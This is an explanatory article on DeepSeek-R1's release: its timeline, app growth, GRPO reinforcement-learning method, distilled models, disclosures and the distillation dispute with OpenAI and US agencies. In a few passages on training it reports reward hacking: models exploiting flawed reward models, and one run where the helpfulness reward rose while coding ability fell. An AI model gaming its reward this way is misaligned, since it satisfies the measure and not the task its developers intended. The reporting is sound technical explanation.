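# DeepSeek-R1's January 2025 release: open weights, visible reasoning and a consumer app

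## What DeepSeek released, and in what order

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It works through a problem at length in writing before it answers, and it scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, a model of the same kind, on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights for anyone to download, described the training in a paper, and made the model free to use on its website and in its phone app. By 27 January, the app was the top free app in the US App Store.

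DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that three computer scientists founded in 2016 to trade by algorithm. According to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*, the fund set up an AI subsidiary in 2019, invested a reported $28 million in computing equipment for it and increased that investment fivefold in 2021. By 2023 the work had outgrown the subsidiary, and High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company, based in Hangzhou, to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). High-Flyer remained its main investor. According to IBM, DeepSeek has published the weights of its models since November 2023, so R1's open release continued an existing practice.

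DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Developers train base models further to make them useful, most often by teaching them to follow instructions. A reasoning model is trained differently, to write out long reasoning with trial steps, checks and corrections before it gives an answer. Researchers call this the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward.

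Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send text to the model and receive text back. Whoever runs such a hosted service can change the model, raise the price or shut the service down. A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run this open-weights model privately and train it further. Developers who publish weights don't have to publish the training data or training code, and DeepSeek published neither.

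DeepSeek released the files under the MIT licence, a short licence familiar to programmers from ordinary software. It lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, provided they keep the copyright notice and accept that there is no warranty.

The release matters beyond the AI industry because people disagree about how societies will meet new AI capabilities. Some expect this to happen in steps, with time to learn from each one, while others expect at least some important capabilities to arrive all at once. Whether R1's arrival was sudden depends on whether one means the ability, the visible reasoning, the downloadable weights or the mass audience, which arrived at different times. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models since the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek had shown a weaker one than R1 that November. Within a week in January 2025, a kind of AI that most people had never tried was on millions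 of phones, and R1's weights could no longer be recalled.

### From o1-preview to the top of the App Store

| Date | Event | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | Hosted use only; OpenAI shows a summary of the reasoning |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview in its web chat | Free hosted use, 50 messages a day, full trace visible; DeepSeek promises an open release |
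| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | Hosted use, limited from $20 a month or unlimited for $200 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | Open weights of a general model, without R1's reasoning training |
| 10 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app enters the US App Store | Free use of V3, with a "Deep-Think" mode |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces the app | The same, now on Android as well |
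| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Open weights, paper, API, and free use on the web and in the app |
| 26–27 January 2025 | The app reaches first place in the US App Store | No new model |

DeepSeek's first public reasoning model was two months old when R1 came out. In its announcement of 20 November, DeepSeek (2024) advertised a "transparent thought process in real-time" and said that open models and an API were coming soon. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* called this transparency a main difference from OpenAI, which showed users only a summary.

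R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on three of six benchmarks, according to DeepSeek's scores in *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. One of the three was AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, where it scored 52.5% against 44.6%. It lost on the benchmarks for graduate-level science, practical coding and logic puzzles. DeepSeek had built R1-Lite-Preview on a smaller base model than V2.5, its main model at the time. Maginative, a trade publication, noted that the company had given no details of the training and no model card, the standard summary of what a model is and how it behaves. DeepSeek had also not named a licence or a date for the open release. People could watch the model work, but only for 50 messages at a time.

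The app came next. Accounts give different launch dates, mostly because it reached different stores on different days. The data firm Sensor Tower put the US release at 10 January, as reported in Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Pandaily's *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025) reported an official launch on 13 January, for iPhones only. *DeepSeek*, the analytics firm Apptopia's entry for the Android version, gives 14 January for Google Play, and DeepSeek announced the app on 15 January. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrongly dates the public chatbot's launch to 20 January, ten days after Sensor Tower's date for the app. The web chat was already open to the public when DeepSeek added R1-Lite-Preview to it in November.

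In the 15 January announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described the app as "powered by world-class DeepSeek-V3" and completely free, with no advertisements and nothing to buy. It also listed a "Deep-Think mode". V3 was not a reasoning model and R1 was not yet out, so some other model must have produced the answers in that mode.

Before R1's release, the "Deep Think" switch in DeepSeek's app almost certainly called R1-Lite-Preview. The web chat had a "Deep Think" switch too, and TestingCatalog's *r1-lite-preview from DeepSeek AI surpasses o1-preview in reasoning* reported in November that it called the preview model. Pandaily described the app's functions as equivalent to those on the web. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, in a report that Yfchuhai reposted, also found that the two did the same things and that conversations synchronised between them. The day after R1's release, GeekPark wrote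 that Deep-Think now called "the latest" R1. The version notes that Apptopia collected are consistent with this, since DeepSeek first wrote "DeepThink (powered by DeepSeek-R1)" in the notes for 21 January.

The simplest reading is that someone who tapped Deep-Think on 12 January got the November preview, and that the same button led to R1 on 20 January. This is an inference, because DeepSeek could have moved an unfinished R1 onto its servers a few days early without telling anyone, and users would have had no sure way to know. DeepSeek reported a considerably higher AIME score for R1 (79.8%) than for the preview (52.5%).

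### What 20 January added

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) announced the following:

- the weights of R1;
- the weights of six smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs;
- a technical paper on the training;
- the MIT licence for the models, with express permission to train other models on what R1 writes;
- an API, with a price list;
- free use of R1 in the web chat.

The paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also covers the release of R1-Zero's weights, which the notice doesn't mention. R1-Zero is a related experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. The paper also includes the comparison with o1 that most early coverage repeated. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above o1, and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its rating on the programming site Codeforces was higher than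 those of 96.3% of human competitors. It scored slightly below o1 on tests of knowledge. These were DeepSeek's own measurements, but within days outside evidence also suggested that R1 was competitive with o1. Jiang, in *Chinese AI disrupter DeepSeek claims top spot in US App Store*, reported that R1 had reached third place on Chatbot Arena, a ranking by researchers at Berkeley, ahead of several versions of o1.

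The six smaller models attracted less notice than R1, but they were more practical for anyone without a data centre. R1, like V3, has more than 600 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. So DeepSeek used a technique called distillation: it took existing open models from two other companies, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, in sizes from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained them on text that R1 had generated. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter version 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini.

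The first of those figures can be compared with the 52.5% that DeepSeek had reported for its hosted preview in November. Competition mathematics is a narrow measure, and the small model would do worse on many other tasks. Still, on that measure, people had gone in two months from 50 messages a day on DeepSeek's servers to a model they could run on a good personal computer, without usage limits or monitoring.

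DeepSeek permitted distillation through both its licence and its terms of service. The MIT licence covers the files, so someone who runs R1 on their own machine can train another model on the results. The terms of service govern what users of the hosted API may do with its answers. DeepSeek changed those terms as well, and announced that API outputs "can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". A company without powerful hardware could therefore buy R1's answers, including the reasoning traces, and use them as training data. TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet iThome, reported that DeepSeek switched to the MIT licence because developers had to spend effort working out what its earlier, non-standard licence allowed.

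DeepSeek opened R1's weights but not its training code, as GeekPark noted in the report on Yfchuhai. The paper lists eight models that DeepSeek was opening, but no training code or data, so anyone who wanted to repeat the training would have to rebuild the software from the description. The TechNode item mistakenly repeated a claim that DeepSeek had fully opened R1's "training source". DeepSeek's description of R1 as a "fully open-source model" probably encouraged the mistake.

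DeepSeek priced R1 far below OpenAI's o1. Developers pay for an API by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, or $0.14 where its servers had recently processed the same text, and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's prices for o1 that day were $15 for input and $60 for output, so R1 cost a little under 4% as much for both. The output price matters more for this kind of model because the reasoning trace counts as output and may run to thousands of tokens for a single question.

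For people who only wanted to chat, Jiang compared DeepSeek's unlimited free use with OpenAI's prices of $200 a month for unlimited o1 or $20 for a limited allowance.

DeepSeek released R1's weights, paper and API on the same day and made the model free for the public to use. GeekPark confirmed that this included the app, where DeepSeek only had to change which model its servers called. The analytics firm FoxData described the launch and the opening of the weights as simultaneous, which is correct for R1 itself. A simultaneous release was unusual, since OpenAI had released the full o1 nearly three months after its preview and never published the weights of either.

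The word fits the wider episode badly, because when R1 came out the app had been in the American store for ten days and visible reasoning traces had been on the web for two months. R1 also did not become the app's default model. TechRadar's *DeepSeek explained* told new users that the chatbot answered with V3 unless they tapped a button marked "DeepThink (R1)". On 27 January, when the app was in first place, DeepSeek's App Store description still named only V3. Some of the people who downloaded the app that week after reading about R1 must have used V3 instead, though their share is unknown.

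### How the app rose

The app's early download figures are estimates from analytics firms. On Friday 24 January, Ariel (2025), in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, reported estimates from one such firm, Appfigures. The app had passed a million downloads across the two stores, about 60% of them on iPhones. China accounted for 35% of the iPhone downloads and the United States for 15%, or roughly 99,000. The American figure ran to Thursday 23 January, four days before the headlines about the app overtaking ChatGPT.

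Economy Middle East, citing Appfigures, reported that the app had 2.6 million downloads by the morning of Monday 27 January. On the US App Store, it rose from 31st place to first in about two days. Ariel still listed it second, behind ChatGPT, at one point on Sunday 26 January, so it probably took the lead that day. On Google Play, it rose from 133rd on 24 January to 14th. Sensor Tower calculated that more than 80% of all downloads had come in the seven days since R1's release. For January as a whole, FoxData estimated 7.29 million downloads from the App Store and 2.71 million from Google Play.

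Dividing these totals by the days between them gives a rough pace. The firms' methods differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Period | Downloads in the period | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 January | at most 0.5 million | at most 50,000 |
| 20–24 January | about 0.5 million | about 120,000 |
| 24–27 January | about 1.6 million | about 500,000 |
| 27–31 January | about 7.4 million | about 1.5 million |

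The counts exclude Android users in mainland China, who get their apps from other stores because Google Play does not operate there, so the Chinese audience was larger than the totals suggest. They also exclude the website, which a16z ranked second in the world among AI products by number of visitors in January. China accounted for 21% of that use, the United States for 9% and India for 8%.

An app can take first place in a store's chart with far fewer users than its rivals, because the chart reflects how fast people are currently installing it. Most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it and didn't need to install it. DeepSeek had 2.6 million installations when it passed ChatGPT in the chart. a16z, using Sensor Tower's estimates from shortly afterwards, put ChatGPT's weekly users on mobile alone at 175 million.

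The dates can rule out the simplest versions of the three obvious explanations for why so many people installed the app: free access, novelty and press coverage. The app was free from the first day but had at most half a million downloads in its first ten days, so being free was evidently not enough. Novelty wasn't enough either, since downloads were slowest when the app was newest, even though it already had a reasoning mode that ran on an earlier model.

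The first acceleration, when the daily rate at least doubled, fits well with the arrival of R1. But the figures can't be used to separate the effect of R1's quality from that of its price. The app's users got something comparable to a paid OpenAI product, and got it free, at the same moment, and DeepSeek never charged for R1 in the app in any country. Appfigures' *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival* (2025) classed 83% of the app's reviews as positive, against 89% for ChatGPT, and found frequent praise for speed and ease of use. These reviews are good evidence that people liked the app, but weak evidence of why they sought it out.

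The second and larger acceleration began around 24 January, four days after the release. No new model appeared that weekend. The closest thing to a product change in the version notes was that users could run DeepThink and web search together, which hardly explains a fourfold rise. News and word of mouth are much more likely causes, as is the app store chart, since everyone who opens the store sees the apps near the top. These grew together and reinforced one another, so daily totals can't separate their effects.

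The fall in technology shares on Monday 27 January came after the app had reached the top of the iPhone download chart, so it cannot have put the app there. Bloomberg's *China's DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) gives the two events in that order. The fall may well have increased downloads afterwards. If FoxData's monthly total is about right, nearly three-quarters of January's downloads came from 27 to 31 January.

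American news would not explain why many of the early users downloaded the app. Estimates from 24 January, before the app had led any American chart, put Algeria first in Google Play downloads, followed by Egypt and then the United States. Ariel found this odd enough to check the numbers twice. China was the largest source of iPhone downloads, and ChatGPT was not available there, so DeepSeek's app did not have to overtake it.

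## How R1 was trained and what the paper disclosed

Other developers badly wanted to know how DeepSeek had trained R1, because OpenAI had not published how it trained its own reasoning models. In its paper, DeepSeek described its method but left out several numerical details.

The paper describes how DeepSeek trained both the experimental R1-Zero and R1. R1's training had more stages and reused some of R1-Zero's output.

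Both models start from V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks called experts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explained in an analysis of R1 that the model uses eight of these for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing only as much computation per token as a much smaller one. This mattered for R1 because reinforcement learning requires the model to write enormous amounts of text.

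### R1-Zero, step by step

Each step of R1-Zero's training went as follows.

1. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, or about 25,000 words.
2. A program gave each answer a reward. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In programming it ran the code against a set of tests. The model could also earn a reward for format, by setting its reasoning off from its final answer with markers.
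3. The training software compared the 16 answers to each question and adjusted the weights, so that the better answers became more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. The reward for correctness did not depend on how the model had reached its result.

The method works much better in subjects where a program can check the answers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* pointed out that a program can verify a sum, whereas people disagree about what makes a reply helpful. DeepSeek later listed the reasoning questions it had used for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 on fixing bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

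For tasks whose answers are harder to check, developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek did not use one for R1-Zero because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in the reward model and earn high rewards for poor answers, a problem known as reward hacking. A fixed rule that checks whether a number is correct is much harder to exploit.

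### How GRPO turns rewards into training

DeepSeek used a method of its own, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to adjust the weights. For each answer, the software calculates an advantage, which measures how much better or worse that answer did than the others to the same question. If the rewards in a group of G answers are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

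Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the right answer's text considerably more likely and each wrong answer's text somewhat less likely.

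The contrast can be sharper with 16 answers, and the rarer outcome in a group always has the stronger effect. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.87 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If 15 are right, each of them has an advantage of about 0.26 and the wrong one has about −3.87.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, except possibly from the format reward. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer some of the time, which helps explain why the base model mattered so much. Epoch AI likewise said that a strong base model earns its first rewards sooner and gives training more to reinforce.

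In early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and above.

The rest of GRPO limits how far the model can move at once. For each answer, the software takes the ratio ρᵢ between the probability that the updated model would write it and the probability that the earlier version would. The quantity that the training tries to raise, averaged over the group, is:

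min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL

The clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1, so making a good answer more likely brings no further gain once the ratio reaches 1 + ε. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a saved reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which let the model change substantially over thousands of steps.

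Most developers had used an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for this kind of training. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward for an answer that is only half finished. This network adds a lot of computation and memory, and the prediction is especially hard for long reasoning because the model may later discard what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of this prediction.

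In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO once the researchers had tuned it. This suggests that GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less computation and tuning.

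### The rise on AIME and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek reported the 77.9% figure in later versions of its paper, after giving 71.0% in the first preprint.

The higher figure may come from a later point in the same run. Epoch AI estimated from the charts in the first preprint that the run lasted about 8,000 steps, while the later versions give 10,400. But R1-Zero's MATH-500 scores and Codeforces rating are identical in the old and new versions, which would be odd if the model had trained for longer in between. Either figure is consistent with the main finding that reinforcement learning on checkable answers turned a model that failed most of these problems into one that solved most of them.

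DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's accuracy during training on an easier set of competition problems, grouped by difficulty. Accuracy quickly reached 90–95% on the easier levels and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The most discussed passage of the January paper describes what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". While solving an equation, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait", flagged an aha moment and began rechecking its steps. Nobody had trained it on examples of checking its work. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model can develop advanced ways of solving problems if it simply has the right incentives.

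DeepSeek later supported the anecdote with counts. Three people chose a list of words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the researchers measured how often R1-Zero used them. By the end of training, the total had risen five- to sevenfold. Use of "wait" rose more abruptly. R1-Zero hardly used the word early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it in large bursts after step 8,000.

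Some of the late surge in "wait" probably followed from a setting that DeepSeek's engineers changed. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and DeepSeek reported that answer lengths and scores both jumped at that point. Rechecking uses up tokens, so under the lower limit a model that rechecked could run out of room before it reached a result and get no reward. With twice the room, it could recheck and still finish. The counts are too coarse to show whether the surge began just before the change or just after it. The change can't account for the slower rise in reflective words during the thousands of steps before it.

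R1-Zero's training strengthened a habit of reflection that was already present but rare in its base model, V3-Base. According to the DeepSeek-AI Team, V3-Base was originally trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many examples of written-out reasoning. This allowed it to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the effective ones. The result is still notable because nobody had to label the habit or ask for it.

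DeepSeek reduced the human-like language in its descriptions of the model after comments from referees at the journal Nature, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but would have made a poor product. It mixed languages within one answer, probably because V3-Base had trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and its reasoning was often hard to read. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges the quality of answers to general requests, whereas V3 scored 70.0%. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems while keeping R1-Zero's reasoning ability.

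DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of long reasoning, which it called cold-start data. R1-Zero generated the initial answers. DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more answers in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on these examples before any reinforcement learning.

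The annotators' work shaped the style of the reasoning that users later read in the app. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose examples whose reasoning used "I" because users found this more engaging. It warned in the later version of the paper that the style could lead people to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflected DeepSeek's design choices.

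DeepSeek then trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, as it had R1-Zero, but added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This kept R1 from switching between languages, and DeepSeek accepted the slight loss of performance it caused.

DeepSeek then used the model from this stage to write a much larger set of examples. It generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, discarding reasoning that mixed languages or had overlong paragraphs. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of which came from V3's training data. Of the 804,745 examples in total, about half were mathematics and a quarter were code. DeepSeek went back to the original V3-Base and trained it on the whole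 set.

The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the fixed rules for reasoning questions and used reward models for everything else, trained on rankings of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well. In one experiment, DeepSeek ran into the problem it had avoided with R1-Zero, as the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell.

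DeepSeek tested the model after each stage on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. The company called the unfinished versions of R1 "Dev".

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base trained on cold-start examples | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 81.8% | 30.4% |
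| Dev3 | V3-Base trained on about 800,000 examples | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 | Dev3 after the second round of reinforcement learning | 83.5% | 34.4% |

Surprisingly, Dev3 did about as well as its predecessor, even though it started again from V3-Base and only learned to imitate written examples, mostly from that predecessor. Once a model has found good ways to reason, training another copy on text alone can pass on most of the ability. Epoch AI saw this as a reason OpenAI might want to keep its own models' reasoning private.

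The extra training brought little improvement in competition mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese national mathematics contest (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The gains were in programming and general usefulness. R1's Codeforces rating was 2,029, up from R1-Zero's 1,444, and it scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

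Scientific American described R1 as the product of "pure reinforcement learning", which is true only of R1-Zero.

### The six distilled models

DeepSeek also used the same set of about 800,000 examples to train the six smaller Qwen and Llama models it released with R1. It did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models. The table shows DeepSeek's results, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model without reasoning training, for comparison.

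| Model that DeepSeek trained further | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1,481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1,691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1,205 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1,633 |
| GPT-4o (not distilled) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |

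DeepSeek wrote that the 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o "across the board", but by its own figures GPT-4o was 0.8 points ahead on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The limits of distillation are clearer in the smallest model, which solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on the same science test. Distillation passed on problem-solving methods much more readily than knowledge.

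DeepSeek tested whether applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model would work as well as distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science questions. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, about the same as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. The distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. It also scored higher on the other three benchmarks, by margins from under 3 points on MATH-500 to 17 on LiveCodeBench.

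DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, while progress beyond the best existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning. Its comparison left out the cost of training the large model first, which makes distillation look cheaper than it is. But by January 2025 everyone else could avoid that cost by downloading R1 and distilling from it.

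This was also only one training run on one base model. DeepSeek found that adding reinforcement learning after distillation brought significant further gains, but left further study of this to others.

### R1's scores beside V3 and OpenAI's models

DeepSeek compared R1 with its own V3 and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and the full o1. SWE-bench Verified, in the last row, measures whether a model can fix real problems reported in software projects.

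| Benchmark | V3 | o1-mini | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 60.0% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,820 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 41.6% | 48.9% | 49.2% |

R1 and V3 share a base model, so the difference between their columns is roughly the effect of the reasoning training. That training doubled the AIME score and raised the Codeforces rating from slightly above the average competitor to the top 4%. The gain on practical software work was only seven points, which DeepSeek attributed to using very little training data of that kind.

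R1's lead over o1 on AIME was too small to be meaningful. The competition has 30 problems, and the gap of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. On GPQA Diamond, o1 was clearly ahead. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's published reports instead of running the model itself, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Epoch AI found 11 benchmarks with scores for both models, and o1 was ahead on six. It expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the comparisons that favor their own models.

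A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions or something close to them. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics training data because they overlapped with test questions, but it conceded that its method could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for V3, so R1 could solve new problems, though slightly less well than o1.

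All these scores date from January 2025. By late 2026, the leading models had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard when R1 was released, and AI systems were proving famous open conjectures in mathematics.

### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

In January 2025, DeepSeek published an outline of the method, including the GRPO formula, the kinds of reward, the order of the stages and the approximate size of the large set of examples. It also reported two approaches that had failed. The first was to reward each step of the reasoning separately. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was right, and using a trained model to grade steps made the process prone to reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches and had worked in the Go program AlphaGo. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek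 could not train a good enough network to guide the search. These reports saved other developers time, because both ideas were popular guesses about how o1 worked.

The first paper omitted many of the settings needed to repeat the training run. When Epoch AI estimated how much computation the run had taken, it could not find the number of questions per step or the number of answers per question. It used figures from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and warned that this was the largest uncertainty in its estimate. The true figures were 32 and 16, which gives 512 answers per step, so Epoch AI's assumption of 65,536 was 128 times too high.

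DeepSeek supplied those figures in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. A long supplement added the make-up of the training questions, the main settings, the cost of training, counts of reflective words, the reward-hacking experiment and a set of safety tests. Scientific American reported that R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, called it "a very welcome precedent". In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the original preprint with an enlarged one that put much the same material in a single document.

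DeepSeek kept R1's training data private. In the enlarged preprint, it wrote that it was releasing its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data "to the public at xxx", with a placeholder instead of an address, and that it had given the data to the referees as an attachment. Readers got three sample answers from the set of 800,000. DeepSeek published code for running R1 but not for training it.

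Even less is public about V3-Base's training data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades AI developers on what they disclose. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek no points for identifying its public datasets, web crawler, sources of licensed data or annotators, but did give it credit for explaining how it used models to generate data. CRFM also quoted two DeepSeek statements that seem to conflict. The Nature supplement describes V3-Base's training data as exclusively web pages and e-books, while a general notice about DeepSeek's models mentions data licensed from other companies. The notice may refer to other models or later stages of training, but DeepSeek has not published enough to tell.

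Some academics thought that Nature should have asked for more disclosure. The critic who wrote *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* had published a commentary in another journal, objecting that the account of the training data was opaque and the work was difficult to reproduce. The objection is fair if reproducing the work means repeating it exactly. An outside team could try the method on its own questions, but it could not check what R1 had been trained on, which was the subject of the dispute with OpenAI.

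### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, news outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train R1. If so, DeepSeek would have distilled OpenAI's models without permission, using much the same process it later invited others to use on R1. Its own method would also account for less of its results.

During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, the DeepSeek-AI Team stated that it had added no synthetic data to the web pages and e-books used to train V3-Base. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model might have learned indirectly. The team added that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's outputs in the final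 phase of that training.

The concession is unremarkable, since by 2024 the web contained a lot of text from ChatGPT and any company that crawled it would have collected some. The denial covers the base model's training data and the reasoning examples, but it doesn't clearly cover the general examples that DeepSeek reused from V3's later training. DeepSeek hasn't fully disclosed where those examples came from.

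For the reasoning itself, the evidence favours DeepSeek. Because OpenAI showed only summaries, nobody could simply have collected o1's full traces and trained on them. DeepSeek also ran an experiment that bears directly on the suspicion. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview existed. That model could not have read any text from o1. Its AIME score still reached 22.3%, while the ordinary instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. The gain is modest, but it shows that the method can work without OpenAI's reasoning models. (DeepSeek's earlier attempts at this size had failed, and Qwen2-Math's specialised training in mathematics probably made the difference.)

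Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Tunstall could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts had shown that DeepSeek's training method probably didn't need them.

In September 2026, several US agencies made a much broader accusation, alleging in a joint statement that Chinese companies had been distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) listed six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and described millions of exchanges with American models. China's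 Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

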